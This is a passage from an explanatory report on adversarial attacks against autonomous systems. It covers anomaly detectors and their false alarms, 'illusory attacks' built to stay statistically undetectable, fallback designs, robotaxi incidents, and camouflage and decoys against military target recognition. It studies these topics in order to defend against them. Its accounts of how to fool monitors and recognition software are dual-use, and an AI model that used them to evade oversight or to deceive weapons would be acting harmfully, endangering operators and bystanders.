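Most detectors look for *out-of-distribution inputs*, meaning inputs unlike those in the training data. Some use the agent's own uncertainty. For example, a developer can train an *ensemble*, a group of networks that learn the same task from different random starting points, and raise an alarm when they disagree. *Benchmark for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mohammed and Valdenegro-Toro, 2021) compared three uncertainty methods on environments with altered physics or corrupted images, and ensembles detected the changes best. But networks trained on the same data can agree on a wrong answer, and a single network can be confident in one,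 as KataGo was.

A detector can also measure how far an input lies from the training data. This works for a camera covered in mud but may miss an adversarial disturbance, which is designed to stay close to an ordinary input. Measuring distance in the network's internal activations can reveal more, but in the earlier robot experiments, harmless opponents also produced unusual activations.

Comparing sensors makes an attack harder to hide. If satellite positioning puts a vehicle 200 metres from where its wheel rotations imply it should be, at least one of the two measurements is wrong, and an attacker would have to falsify both consistently to avoid detection. The comparison doesn't show which sensor to trust, and it can't detect a problem when every sensor accurately records a misleading scene, such as an opponent lying on the ground.

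Finally, a detector can check whether each observation plausibly follows from earlier ones. *Out-of-Distribution Dynamics Detection* (2021) describes detectors that predict the next observation and raise an alarm when the prediction fails. In *Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection for Reinforcement Learning*, Nasvytis, Sandbrink and Foerster (2024) designed DEXTER to detect disturbances that are correlated over time. It treats the observations as a time series, extracts hundreds of features, and looks for unusual combinations. *DEEDEE* (2025) uses only two statistics and reports a substantial reduction in computation.

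### How good the detectors are

*OOD-RL-Bench* (2026) compares eight detectors on nine kinds of anomaly in a simulated spacecraft landing. Corrupted observations and sudden changes of regime were easy to detect. A detector that measures how common a state is was best at detecting a stuck actuator. PEDM, which uses a learned model of how the environment changes, was best at detecting altered dynamics, but with a longer delay. On delayed observations, a detector can seem to work until someone checks its false alarms and compares it with an uninformative baseline.

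*Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes a larger comparison, of fifteen detectors across six environments. The paper's new detector scored 0.958 on AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen abnormal case gets a higher alarm score than a randomly chosen normal one (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect). It was designed to contrast how likely each change is forwards and in reverse, but it had no demonstrable advantage over a version that used only the forward likelihood.

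A detector with an AUROC of 0.958 can still miss many abnormal cases, and how many it misses at a given false-alarm rate depends on how the scores are distributed. If normal and abnormal scores both follow bell curves of equal width, it catches about 55 percent of abnormal cases when it raises false alarms on 1 percent of normal ones. Under the same assumption, catching 99 percent at that false-alarm rate would require an AUROC of about 0.9995.

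### Why most alarms can be false

Even with a detector that good, most alarms would be false if corrupted inputs were rare. Suppose 1 input in 1,000 is corrupted, and the detector flags 99 percent of corrupted inputs and 1 percent of clean ones. A million inputs would then divide as follows.

| Input | Alarm | No alarm |
|---|---:|---:|
| Corrupted | 990 | 10 |
| Clean | 9,990 | 989,010 |

The share of alarms that are real is

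990 / (990 + 9,990) ≈ 9%

For half the alarms to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.1 percent.

With a camera that takes thirty frames a second, a 1 percent false-alarm rate means about 18 false alarms a minute. A system that acted on each one would hardly move. If the errors were independent, requiring alarms on three frames in a row would cut this to about one false alarm in nine hours. But errors usually aren't independent, since sun glare can spoil every frame for several seconds. Waiting for more frames also delays the response to a real attack.

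The right response depends on how much harm a mistake would do. In the example there are about ten false alarms for every real one, so a fallback is worth using only if it prevents more than ten times as much harm in a real case as it causes in a false one. Slowing a delivery robot for a second easily meets that standard, but ditching a drone in a field may not. A designer can therefore use a mild response for a weak alarm and keep the disruptive one for an alarm that persists or that a second sensor supports.

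The attack rate of 1 in 1,000 is also hard to know in advance, because the attacker sets it. The attacker may also choose to strike just after an operator has dismissed a dozen false alarms. *Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning* warns that false alarms can teach operators to ignore real ones.

### Attacks that look like normal operation

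An attacker who knows about the detector can try to avoid setting it off. Franzmeyer and colleagues call their method an *illusory attack*. It lowers the victim's return while keeping what the victim experiences statistically close to normal:

minimise E[victim's return], subject to D_KL(P_normal ‖ P_attacked) ≤ κ

P_normal gives the probability of each whole sequence of observations and actions as the victim would record it without the attack, and P_attacked gives the probability with the attack. D_KL is the divergence defined earlier, and κ is the attacker's limit on how detectable the attack may be.

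Franzmeyer and colleagues illustrate illusory attacks with an agent that sees one of two situations and picks one of two actions. Situation A occurs a third of the time and B two-thirds. An attacker who always shows the agent the wrong situation reduces its average return from 1 to 0, but the agent then sees A two-thirds of the time, which reveals the attack over many episodes. An illusory attacker always shows B when the truth is A, and shows A half the time when the truth is B. The agent still sees A a third of the time, as it would without an attack, so its observations don't reveal the change. Its average return is 1/6, slightly higher than under the first attack.

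On a longer task, an attacker can invent a plausible starting state and then use the environment's normal rules to calculate each later observation from the victim's actions. In effect, the victim operates a consistent simulation while the real machine does something else.

The limit κ restricts every possible detector. If a detector has false-alarm rate α and detection rate D, then

α log(α/D) + (1 − α) log[(1 − α)/(1 − D)] ≤ κ

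With a false-alarm rate of 3 percent and κ = 0.01, no detector can catch more than about 6 percent of attacked episodes. The attacker can't repeat the attack indefinitely without being detected, because the divergence adds up across episodes. If the detector pools evidence from 100 independent episodes, the limit rises to about 69 percent. More data never helps against what Franzmeyer and colleagues call a *perfect* illusory attack, in which κ is zero.

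The researchers tested the attacks on four simulated control tasks, with 1,000 episodes per condition. Each victim had a detector that accumulated evidence over time and was set to a 3 percent false-alarm rate. The detector caught older attacks nearly every time but caught the learned illusory attacks very rarely. Without detection, the older attacks did more damage than the illusory ones, but they did almost none when the researchers counted the attacker's gain as zero in every episode the detector flagged.

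That scoring rule assumes that the victim has a fallback that cancels the attacker's gain. Franzmeyer and colleagues acknowledge that a real system may not have one. They also gave the attacker the environment's rules and access to the victim's policy, and ran all their experiments in simulation.

Ten people in a study usually recognised videos of the older attacks as suspicious, but they were about as likely to accept videos of illusory attacks as they were to accept normal videos. The sample is too small to show that nobody could tell the difference.

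Stealth may also make the victim's behaviour easier to predict. Under a perfect illusory attack, the victim's observations and actions have the same probabilities as in normal operation, so the attacker avoids the strange inputs that make a network behave erratically. Matching these probabilities also limits what the attacker can make the victim do. A machine that opens fire in 1 percent of normal episodes will also open fire in 1 percent of attacked ones, but the attack may cause it to fire competently at the wrong target.

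Detection research has continued since, including work on DEXTER, which Foerster, one of the researchers behind illusory attacks, helped design. Better detectors can catch attacks that leave a statistical trace, but not a perfect illusory attack if they only have the falsified observations. To catch one, a defender would need information the attacker doesn't control, such as readings from a separate sensor with its own protected connection. Franzmeyer and colleagues likewise recommend protecting the observation channels.

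### Stopping, slowing, returning and handing over

After an alarm, the system needs a response that is safe in its current situation.

| Response | Suits | Dangerous or useless when |
|---|---|---|
| Stop | A warehouse robot on a level floor | The system is an aircraft in flight or a car on a railway crossing |
| Slow down | A vehicle with degraded but usable sensing | Traffic behind is fast, or the sensors miss an obstacle entirely |
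| Return home | A drone with enough power and a trusted position | An attacker has falsified the position |
| Hand over to a person | A slow process with an attentive operator | Seconds matter, or the attacker has cut the link |
| Switch to a simple controller | A machine with well-understood physics | The simple controller gets the same false data |

Stopping can be unsafe even for the warehouse robot. An arm that stops while pressing someone against a shelf keeps pressing, so it may need to release its force or back away. Slowing is often a good first response because it keeps other options open. At half the speed, a vehicle has a quarter of the kinetic energy and needs about a quarter of the braking distance.

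Returning home depends heavily on perception, so it is less cautious than it looks. A drone with a falsified position will fly to the wrong place, and may cross a border or fly over a crowd on the way. Landing where it is would be safer, provided the drone can detect what is underneath.

A handover shifts the problem to a person who may have been doing something else and who sees the same corrupted camera image. The system also needs something safe to do until the person responds.

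### The Simplex design

The *Simplex architecture* keeps a simple controller in reserve. *An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability for the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Vehicles* (2022) compares it to a driving instructor's car with two sets of controls. A complex controller, such as a neural network, normally drives. A monitor checks the system's state and the complex controller's commands, and switches to the simple controller before the complex one can cause an accident.

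*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) explains that the simple controller only has to keep the system safe or bring it back to safety, in a way that engineers can verify. The controller often just halts the machine, but an aircraft needs a different fallback. In Auto GCAS, which keeps aircraft from flying into the ground, the backup is a preset roll-and-pull manoeuvre, according to *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021).

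Deciding when to switch is the difficult part, because the monitor must act while the simple controller can still prevent the accident. Take a cart moving at constant speed v towards an obstacle. If the monitor checks every Δ seconds and the brakes slow the cart at rate b, it has to switch when the distance to the obstacle is no more than

vΔ + v²/2b

A machine that moves at 2 metres per second, checks its input every 0.1 seconds and brakes at 2 metres per second squared can travel 1.2 metres before it stops. More complex machines need a *reachability analysis*, which calculates every state the machine could enter in the next moments.

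The guarantee protects against a bad controller, but false perception can defeat it. If the cart's sensor may be wrong by up to 0.3 metres, the monitor can switch to the brake controller at 1.5 metres and keep the cart safe. If an attacker removes the obstacle from the data, nothing in the data will trigger the monitor or the brake controller. The certified bounds in the previous section also depend on a limit that the attacker may exceed. A separate bumper or laser scanner for the monitor would restore some protection.

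Some later designs relax the requirement for a verified backup. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) describes a design that checks the backup's planned commands while the system runs, so even the backup can be a neural network. In the paper's simulation, this prevented collisions within groups of F-16 aircraft even though the networks sometimes gave unsafe commands.

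The system also needs a rule for returning control to the network. Phan, Grosu and colleagues (2019) point out in *Neural Simplex Architecture* that in the traditional version, the simple controller keeps control permanently once it takes over. An attacker can therefore disable the network for good by causing one alarm. Phan and colleagues added a way to switch back, and *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) allows switching back once the system is safe and stable. However, switching back too readily would let an attacker make the machine alternate between the two controllers.

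### Two robotaxi cases in San Francisco

In July 2023, activists in San Francisco disabled driverless taxis by putting traffic cones on their bonnets. In a video reported on by Fortune (2023), the group Safe Street Rebel told viewers to check first that the car was empty. At the time, California's utilities regulator was considering whether to let Waymo and Cruise expand their services. The group could disable the cars without knowing anything about the software except that it would make the car stop.

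The cars probably stopped as a fallback for an unexpected object, but this is unconfirmed. According to an NPR story carried by KQED and LAist, neither company answered questions about why a cone disables the cars. If stopping was a fallback, it worked as intended in that a car with an obstruction near its sensors stayed put. But the activists could use this to take cars out of service, and a stopped taxi can also block traffic. Reliably disabling the cars did not stop the regulator from approving the expansion.

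The second case was an accident with no attacker. On 2 October 2023, a human-driven car struck a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a Cruise taxi. The taxi also hit her, then dragged her about 20 feet while trying to pull over, leaving her trapped and seriously injured, according to IoT World Today's *Cruise Recalls, Updates Its Self-Driving Cars After Accident*.

Cruise explained the manoeuvre in its recall filing with NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator. After a collision, the car could either stay where it was or pull over out of traffic, depending on who was involved, where the impact occurred and how severe it appeared. Cruise said that the software could wrongly choose to pull over after hitting a pedestrian who was low on the ground in front of the car, and that this problem "played a role" in the car's response.

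Pulling over is sensible after a minor bump on a busy road, but it's terrible when someone is under the car. The fallback relied on the car's perception of the collision when that perception was likely to be poor. Cruise recalled 950 vehicles, and Krisher (2023) reported for the Associated Press that the updated cars would remain stationary in similar cases. Remaining stationary has drawbacks too, as the cone protests show, but blocking a lane is plainly better than dragging a person.

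### What the US directive requires of weapons

*DoDD 3000.09* (2023), the US Department of Defense directive on autonomy in weapon systems, sets a fallback for weapons that cannot complete an engagement within the time, area and other limits that the commander and operator intended. Such a weapon must "terminate the engagement or obtain additional operator input before continuing". The directive also calls for measures that give sufficient confidence that weapons will work against adaptive adversaries using realistic countermeasures.

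Scharre (2023), of the think tank CNAS, notes that the geographic limit was new in 2023 and that "sufficient confidence" replaced a stricter requirement to "ensure" these results.

The rule helps only if the weapon or its operator detects that the engagement has gone outside its limits. A weapon that misidentifies a civilian lorry as its target may complete the engagement on time and inside the permitted area, with no sign of trouble. An area limit still protects everyone outside it when the weapon misidentifies a target, provided that the weapon's position reading is correct. If an attacker jams the link to the operator, the only permitted choice left is to end the engagement, which may be what the attacker wants.

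The 2023 wording may no longer be current. On 5 June, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered that the directive be updated within 90 days and reviewed every year. A Bloomberg report, published by NDTV as *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, describes revised US targeting guidance in which AI would start actions while people monitor them. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical decisions. If people move from starting actions to monitoring them, asking for operator input becomes a weaker safeguard, because the operator will have less time and know less about the situation.

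### Whether a known fallback helps both sides

If a fallback is published, an attacker knows what will happen after an alarm. Whether this also helps the defender depends on the fallback. In the invented case of the armed machine, engaging is the worst outcome for both sides, scored at −5 for the machine and −4 for the attacker. Suppose that without a fallback, manipulation makes the machine withdraw 70 percent of the time and engage 30 percent.

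| Response to manipulation | Victim's average payoff | Attacker's average payoff |
|---|---:|---:|
| No fallback | −2.2 | −0.5 |
| Always withdraw | −1 | +1 |
| Always hold without firing | 0 | 0 |

If an attack happens, both sides do better with the withdrawal fallback than with none. But an attacker who knows these numbers wouldn't attack a machine without a fallback, because the attacker would lose on average. Once the machine reliably withdraws, the attacker gains by setting off the alarm on purpose. The owner's result falls from 0 to −1 because the machine has become more predictable.

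Unpredictability still isn't a good defence. An attacker may underestimate the chance of engagement and attack anyway, and a faulty sensor can produce the same dangerous response without an attack. Holding fire avoids both problems in this example because it rules out the harmful response without giving the attacker what it wants. If the attacker could walk past a machine that holds its fire, the payoffs would change, and the owner would need another way to guard the position, such as a locked gate or a human guard.

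Even a well-chosen fallback applies only to the attacks that the system detects. If the detector catches 90 percent of attacks, the chance of an engagement falls from 30 to 3 percent, and the outcome of the undetected attacks still depends on how the network responds to the false input.

A builder can announce that the machine never fires when its sensors disagree, but keep secret how much disagreement triggers the rule. An attacker then knows that triggering the rule won't make the machine fire, but not how to trigger it reliably. The announcement also helps people nearby, who need to know what the machine won't do but don't need to know the threshold.

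## Assessing camouflage and decoys against military target recognition

*Automatic target recognition* is software that detects and classifies possible military targets in sensor data. Some systems only mark objects for an analyst to review, while others choose a weapon's target. An opponent can try to hide real targets from the software, so that a weapon has fewer to choose from, or add false ones, so that it has more.

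### From the sensor to the decision

A drone that hunts military trucks along a road records the scene with a camera, thermal imager or radar. A detector marks the parts of the image that may contain an object, and a classifier gives each object a label and a confidence score. A tracker links the detections across frames, so that the system follows one moving truck instead of finding a new one in every frame. A person or a software rule then decides whether to strike. Newdick (2026), in *Russian Trucks Get ‘Dazzle’ Paint To Throw Off AI-Enabled Drones*, explains that if paint distorts a truck's appearance enough, the software's confidence score may be too low for an attack.

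An error at one stage of perception can cause the next stage to fail. *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence*, a 2022 study by Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues published by the US research organisation RAND, gives an example from a civilian accident. In 2018 an Uber test car killed a woman who was walking her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. According to the study, the car's software detected something in the road but changed its label for her at least six times in the last 5.6 seconds before the crash. Each change erased the record of her movement, so the software could not predict that she would cross the car's path. A military tracker with the same design would keep losing a vehicle whose label kept changing.

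The stage at which people review intelligence also affects which errors they can catch. The RAND study describes a near future in which people can examine only a small share of incoming intelligence. Software screens the rest, and people review whatever it reports as a target. They can therefore catch false targets, but they never see the targets the software missed.

### A missed target, a false target and a wrong class

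The table lists what a weapon may do after each error. Its builder decides which of these responses are possible.

| Error | Example | What the weapon may do |
|---|---|---|
| Missed target | The software reports nothing where a truck is | Search on, strike another object, or run out of time |
| False target | The software reports a dummy gun as a gun | Fire at it, or ask its operator |
| Wrong class | The software finds a vehicle but gives it the wrong label | Ignore a real target, strike something harmless, or ask its operator |

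Misclassification matters only if the wrong label changes the decision. A weapon may still strike a truck that the software labels a tank, but a truck labeled a building may escape, just as if the software had missed it.

A weapon requests operator input only when something triggers the request, such as a low score or a conflict between sensors. The US fallback rule described in the previous section therefore does not help with a false target that gets a high score.

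Missed targets look like the safest of the three errors, but they can put other people at risk. Suppose a drone flies along a road and strikes the first vehicle that its software accepts as a military truck. Twenty civilian lorries use the road for every military truck. The software accepts 90 percent of the military trucks and, by mistake, 1 percent of the civilian lorries. For every military truck on the road there are then 0.9 correct acceptances and 20 × 0.01 = 0.2 wrong ones, so the share of strikes that hit civilian lorries is

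0.2 / (0.9 + 0.2) ≈ 18%

Now suppose camouflage cuts the acceptance rate for military trucks to 30 percent:

0.2 / (0.3 + 0.2) = 40%

The software treats each civilian lorry as before, but the drone lets more military trucks go by, so it meets more lorries before it strikes. These numbers are invented, and some real drones would run out of battery before striking anything. An operator who rejected 95 percent of the wrongly accepted lorries would cut the two shares to about 1 and 3 percent. Camouflage that works as intended can still shift the danger to other people using the road, who are often on the same side of the front as the hidden trucks.

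### RAND's attempts to hide a target

The 2022 RAND study is often a starting point for judging whether such attacks would work in war. Recognition software has changed a good deal since then, so the study should be treated as historical.

The study's first experiment measured how much an attacker gains from knowing the victim's software. It used CIFAR-10, a public set of about 60,000 tiny pictures of ten kinds of object, such as cars, dogs and ships. It used no military imagery. A simple network labelled 73 percent of the clean pictures correctly. Zhang and colleagues then attacked this network with the one-step method described at the start. When the test assumed that the attacker did not have the original network, they computed the disturbances on their own stand-in network.

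| What the attacker knew | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---:|
| Everything, including the network's parameters | 8% |
| The training data and the design | 10% |
| The design only | 15% |
| The training data only | 16% |
| Neither | 18% |

Guessing among ten equally common kinds of object would score 10 percent, so even the attacker who knew nothing about the network brought its accuracy close to chance. Keeping everything secret preserved only ten percentage points of accuracy. Blurring the attacker's training pictures, to imitate a different sensor, preserved two more. The researchers suggest that the pictures may be so alike that any stand-in network resembles the one under attack, and they advise the US Department of Defense to repeat the test on its own models.

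The experiment also let the attacker control every pixel, which no camouflage can do. Accuracy drops by the same amount whether the network labels a truck as a car or as a frog, but mistaking a truck for a car might not change what a weapon does.

The field tests were closer to the military problem. The researchers drove a Jeep around a remote property while a drone filmed it from heights of up to 400 feet, with and without printed adversarial patches on the vehicle or beside its route. They ran the video through three detectors and assumed that the attacker had complete knowledge of each. When they added the patches digitally, detection fell almost to zero. The printed patches worked only below about 100 feet, because the camera could not resolve their patterns from higher up.

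Even where the printed patches worked, they would not necessarily have protected the Jeep. In the examples from 100 feet, the software drew boxes around two objects where there was one vehicle. That counts as a failure to locate the vehicle correctly, but a weapon that flew towards either box could still hit the Jeep. One detector often labelled even the unmodified Jeep as a building, probably because it was trained on satellite images of towns and the researchers were filming in a desert.

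Zhang and colleagues estimate that hiding something from surveillance at realistic distances might take a patch the size of a football field, which is too large for a moving vehicle. They also estimate that, at thirty frames a second, a patch that fooled the software in 99 percent of frames would still let it recognise the vehicle once every 3.3 seconds. This assumes that errors in different frames are independent, but a vehicle looks almost the same from one frame to the next, so the software might miss it for much longer.

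The researchers simulated small reflectors on vehicles in images from *synthetic aperture radar*, which builds a picture from many radar pulses sent out along a flight path. The reflectors lowered the detector's score from 57 to 32 on a scale of 0 to 100 that combines finding the vehicles with labelling them correctly. Reflectors scattered at random in the scene had no effect. After retraining on images with reflectors, the detector scored 56 on vehicles that carried them. A reflector also shows up as a bright spot, which can draw attention to the vehicle and may prompt the defender to send a camera or ask a person to look.

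The researchers also tested software that identifies speakers in intercepted radio messages. It was right 82 percent of the time on clean Mandarin recordings. A sophisticated adversarial attack cut this to 70 percent, while added static cut it to 56 percent and a lower sampling rate to 32 percent. The comparison is a little unfair because the adversarial attack was designed to fool software that transcribes speech. But it supports the study's practical point that an enemy often has cheaper and more effective options than an adversarial attack.

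### How combining sensors moves the errors

A patch that fools a camera does not affect a radar or a radio receiver. Zhang and colleagues therefore recommend combining sensors, but they did not test a combined system and warn that a simple majority vote among the sensors may fail. In the Uber crash, two of the car's three kinds of sensor failed to identify the woman correctly.

The rule for combining the sensors also determines which error becomes more common. Suppose each of three sensors misses 10 percent of real targets and wrongly reports 1 percent of harmless objects as targets, and their errors are independent.

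| Rule for reporting a target | Real targets missed | Harmless objects reported |
|---|---:|---:|
| Any one sensor is enough | 0.1% | 3% |
| Two of three must agree | 2.8% | 0.03% |
| All three must agree | 27% | 0.0001% |

When an opponent can deceive only one of three sensors, the result depends on how many sensors must agree before the system identifies a target. If all three must agree, paint that defeats the camera hides a truck completely. If one is enough, the paint achieves almost nothing, but a dummy that looks right only on radar can draw fire. An opponent who doesn't know the rule can't predict the result.

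The study concludes that adversarial attacks designed to hide objects "pose less risk" to US defence applications than academic research implies. Its evidence is good for printed patches against high-flying cameras. But the conclusion's scope is limited, because the study excluded attacks through a breach of the defender's network and left decoys for later work, citing limited time and resources and its sponsor's preference. Of the three errors, it examined in depth only the failure to detect an object, which does not make a weapon more likely to fire.

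### Russia's striped trucks

In late May 2026, photographs of Russian military trucks with bold black-and-white stripes began to circulate. Ukraine had been using drones to attack supply vehicles far behind the front, on roads that civilian traffic also uses, according to the US-funded broadcaster RFE/RL. With one of these drones, the American-made Hornet, an operator reportedly selects an object, which the software may have flagged, and the drone then completes the attack by itself. It reportedly costs $4,600 to $6,000.

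The stripes resemble the "dazzle" paint that the British navy used in the First World War to make a ship's course and speed hard to judge, but they serve a different purpose on a truck. Todd Humphreys, an aerospace engineer at the University of Texas at Austin, told RFE/RL that the paint pushes a truck "out of distribution" for the classifier. Geert De Cubber of Belgium's military academy agreed that patterns missing from the training images would "certainly" affect the detector.

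The paint might still have little effect on an attack. The researcher Branka Marijan points out in Modern Ghana's *Why Russian trucks in Ukraine are covered in ‘zebra’ camouflage* (2026), a repost of a France 24 article, that it does not change a truck's heat, so a drone that relied on thermal imaging would hardly be affected. Khomenko, in *Russia Revives WWI Dazzle Camouflage to Evade Ukrainian AI Drones*, relays the same objection from the Ukrainian outlet Defense Express. A person can also recognize a painted truck at once. Newdick notes that the stripes make a truck more conspicuous to people, so they help only where no Ukrainian is likely to be watching, in person or through a camera.

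The stage of the attack matters too. Newdick presumes that the paint is meant for the search phase, when the drone looks for something to attack. *Rusové nasadili na frontě „zebrovozy“. Věří, že kamufláž je ochrání před drony*, from the Czech news site iDNES.cz, describes it as a way to confuse the automatic guidance that takes over in the final approach, when jamming may have cut the operator's link. The second idea looks weaker, because software can follow a target through the last seconds by matching each new frame with a stored picture of it, without needing to know that it is a truck. High contrast may even make the matching easier. One Russian military channel quoted by iDNES.cz calls the stripes a doubtful way to confuse such tracking, and another mocks them.

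Ukraine's public response has been dismissive. In UNITED24 Media's *Russia’s “Zebra” Vehicles Are Still Easy Prey for Ukrainian Drones, Commander Says* (2026), Major Mykola Kolesnyk, who commands a drone regiment, promises to hit "these zebras, ostriches, rhinos, whatever they paint themselves as". A spokesman for Brave1, a Ukrainian government body that speeds up the development of military technology, told RFE/RL that Ukraine was continuously adapting to new Russian camouflage but declined to say how. Both have reasons to play down the stripes, and the Russian units have reasons to hope they work.

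None of these reports measures the stripes' effect on recognition or documents a strike that the stripes prevented or diverted. Vesti.bg's *Тактика от 100 години*, which relays an article from The Telegraph, mentions 130 strikes on Russian supply vehicles in May that the monitoring group Tochnyi had located. That figure doesn't show whether the stripes work, because it doesn't separate striped trucks from plain ones and most of the month had passed before the stripes became known. A useful comparison would need the number of striped and plain trucks on the roads, as well as the number of each that were hit.

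Any protection will probably be brief. Humphreys expects that the software would need retraining on thousands of images of painted vehicles, and that Russia could then change the paint, making more retraining necessary. A second pattern, with swirls instead of stripes, had already appeared by the start of June. An article from The Economist, which Infobae reprinted in Spanish, also says any one pattern will probably help only temporarily. It adds that people still fly most combat drones by remote control and are unlikely to be fooled.

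That last point may not hold for long. The Brave1 spokesman told RFE/RL that a human always authorises a strike, but RFE/RL also notes that one operator could supervise several drones like the Hornet at once. An operator watching one camera can spot a striped truck that the software missed, but one supervising six drones will mostly look at what the software flags and will not see the truck, as in RAND's imagined scenario. *Machine Vision Arms Race Continues in Ukraine* (2026), from the UT Austin Radionavigation Laboratory, where Humphreys works, predicts that such tactics will become common as AI takes over more of the flying.

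If the stripes work during the search, the truck's owner still cannot control what the drone does next. It may continue along the road, strike another vehicle or run out of power. The driver of the striped truck is better off in each case, but the effect on other people depends on the drone's software and the traffic.

### A decoy that was meant to draw fire

A decoy gives the opponent much more control over the weapon. Defense One's *To China's war planners, AI is just another thing to deceive* describes a night exercise at Zhurihe, a Chinese army training ground in the Gobi Desert. The Blue Force fired on the Red Force's artillery and appeared to destroy it. When Blue began to move to avoid return fire, the controllers halted the exercise and announced that Blue had already lost more than half of its firing units. The Red commander explained that he had filled the range with dummy guns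 and what he called "professional stand-ins", which imitated the signatures of real units. Blue's sensors and AI-assisted targeting had picked these decoys as targets, and Blue had revealed its own positions by firing at them.

At Zhurihe, Red wanted Blue to fire, because every shot used up Blue's ammunition and showed Red where to aim. In the case of the armed machine discussed earlier, by contrast, engagement was the worst outcome for both sides.

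The consequences were also limited. Red's placement of the dummies had largely determined where Blue would fire, and Red was ready to fire back before Blue could move. The two sides were already fighting, at least for the purposes of the exercise, so Blue's fire did not start a conflict. In a standoff before either side has fired, the same decoys could lead to the first shot of a war.

Blue's response was easier to predict than a drone's response to an unfamiliar paint scheme, because a good decoy resembles the objects that the recognition software learned to find, and the software responds as it would to the real thing. This is a competent failure, as defined earlier. RFE/RL reports another example, in which Russia painted the outlines of submarines and aircraft at its bases to lure missiles onto empty concrete.

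Even so, an opponent who uses decoys can predict averages better than individual shots. Suppose Red has 10 real guns and 30 dummies that Blue can't tell apart, and Blue fires at 12 different objects. On average, 9 shots go to dummies and 3 to guns. The chance that all 12 go to dummies is only 1.5 percent, so Red should expect to lose guns. Blue may also stop firing if it suspects a trick. Zhang and colleagues note that a flood of false targets can occupy the people who review them until the defender has to ignore the software. The opponent then has to predict how people will respond without it.

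The exercise is weak evidence about AI. Defense One doesn't report when it took place or how many dummies or shots were involved, and the explanation comes from the winning commander. Well-made dummies would also have fooled gunners who had no AI, so the result doesn't show that the software made Blue easier to deceive.

### What Chinese writers mean by counter-AI warfare

Defense One describes the exercise as part of a wider Chinese effort called "counter-AI warfare". PLA Daily, the Chinese military's newspaper, describes attacking an enemy's data, algorithms and computing power. It argues that attacking all three at once is the most reliable approach.

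Attacks on data include dummies, junk inputs, and coatings or emitters that make one vehicle's radar, heat and visual signals resemble another's. They aim to make the enemy's systems detect false targets and misclassify real ones. Attacks on algorithms use crafted inputs and unexpected manoeuvres, partly to make the enemy's systems waste time searching, as a weapon does after it misses a target. Attacks on computing power range from strikes on data centres to electromagnetic noise that ties up the enemy's processors.

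The Chinese military also trains its own personnel to deal with deception. In August 2023, an air force drone regiment added "real and fake targets" to its drills for pilots to tell apart. PLA Daily has warned that commanders can come to depend on AI, and recommends exercises in which officers practise recognising and overruling bad machine advice. According to Defense One, human command remains the PLA's default.

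Defense One summarises the goal as making an enemy's AI chase phantoms and miss the real threat. This summary covers the effort a misled system wastes, but not the possibility that it fires at something neither side intended to target. A vehicle that imitates another type can cause this, because the enemy's software may afterwards become less certain about the imitated type. If that type is civilian, the imitation endangers people whom both sides have legal duties to protect.

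### How retraining could widen the target

Defenders usually respond to a new disguise by retraining the software on it. Zhang and colleagues estimate that a defender can develop a countermeasure in days to weeks and deliver a software update within hours, though noticing the deception may take far longer. They expect an adversarial attack to work only once if the defender notices it, because retraining against a known example is easy.

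Marijan warns that retraining a system too aggressively on one pattern could also make it flag harmless lookalikes, including civilian vehicles with logos and buildings with printed designs. This is a hypothesis, and neither she nor any of the other experts offers data showing that it has happened in Ukraine or elsewhere.

Software could plausibly mistake civilian vehicles for military ones in two ways. It might learn the stripes as a shortcut, much as the CoinRun agent learned to head for the end of the level, and treat any striped vehicle as a military truck. iDNES.cz notes that carmakers use similar patterns to disguise new models during tests on European roads. Or the software might learn to ignore paint and rely on a truck's shape, which many military trucks share with civilian ones. De Cubber describes the same danger with buses, saying that software that has learned to find military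 buses should not label school buses as military.

Newdick suggests instead that drones could learn to search for the stripes, because nothing else on the battlefield looks like that and a striped vehicle would be hostile by default. This may be true near the front, but it is a riskier assumption on shared roads far behind it. The assumption also weakens with each new pattern, because software that must recognise stripes, swirls and whatever follows has to accept a wider range of appearances.

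RAND's radar experiment comes closest to testing Marijan's warning. Retraining raised the detector's score on vehicles with reflectors from 32 to 56, almost back to normal. But Zhang and colleagues do not report how the retrained detector responded to reflectors on or near harmless objects, which is the result relevant to the warning.

The invented drone shows why a small change could matter. Suppose retraining restores the acceptance rate for military trucks from 30 to 90 percent, but raises the rate for civilian lorries from 1 to 3 percent. The share of strikes that hit civilian lorries is then

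(20 × 0.03) / (0.9 + 20 × 0.03) = 40%

which is the same as it was when the camouflage was working. The drone would find the trucks again, and its developers might reasonably report that they had beaten the disguise. To detect the problem, they would have to run the old and new versions on the same recordings of ordinary traffic, including vehicles with unusual paint, and count how many each version accepts.

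Retraining could also give the opponent a new decoy. If the software learns that stripes mark a military truck, Russia could paint stripes on wrecks.

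## Judging the escalation risk of attacking an adversary's sensing

A deceived weapon could fire the first shot of a war, so anyone planning to attack an opponent's sensors has to predict how both the opponent's machines and its leaders will react.

### Accidental, inadvertent and deliberate escalation

*How NATO can integrate AI to prevail in future algorithmic warfare* (Kunertova, 2026), a report for the US think tank the Atlantic Council, uses RAND's definition of escalation as "an increase in the intensity or scope of conflict" that crosses a threshold at least one participant considers significant. Each side sets its own thresholds, so a state can cross one without knowing it exists.

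Schneider (2026), in *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Stability*, distinguishes three ways a crisis can lead to the use of nuclear weapons. Her terms also apply to smaller escalations. In *accidental* escalation, a weapon goes off without any leader choosing to use it, for example because someone misunderstood an order or a safety mechanism failed. In *inadvertent* escalation, leaders choose an action without meaning to cross a threshold, but the other side takes it for something worse. For example, an air strike on a radar may look like the start of a nuclear attack if the radar also detects missiles. In *deliberate* escalation, leaders intensify the conflict on purpose, to gain an advantage or avoid defeat.

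### How interference could lead to each kind

CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, applies the same terms to military AI in *Reducing the Risks of Artificial Intelligence for Military Decision Advantage* and describes one pathway to each kind of escalation. The examples below are invented.

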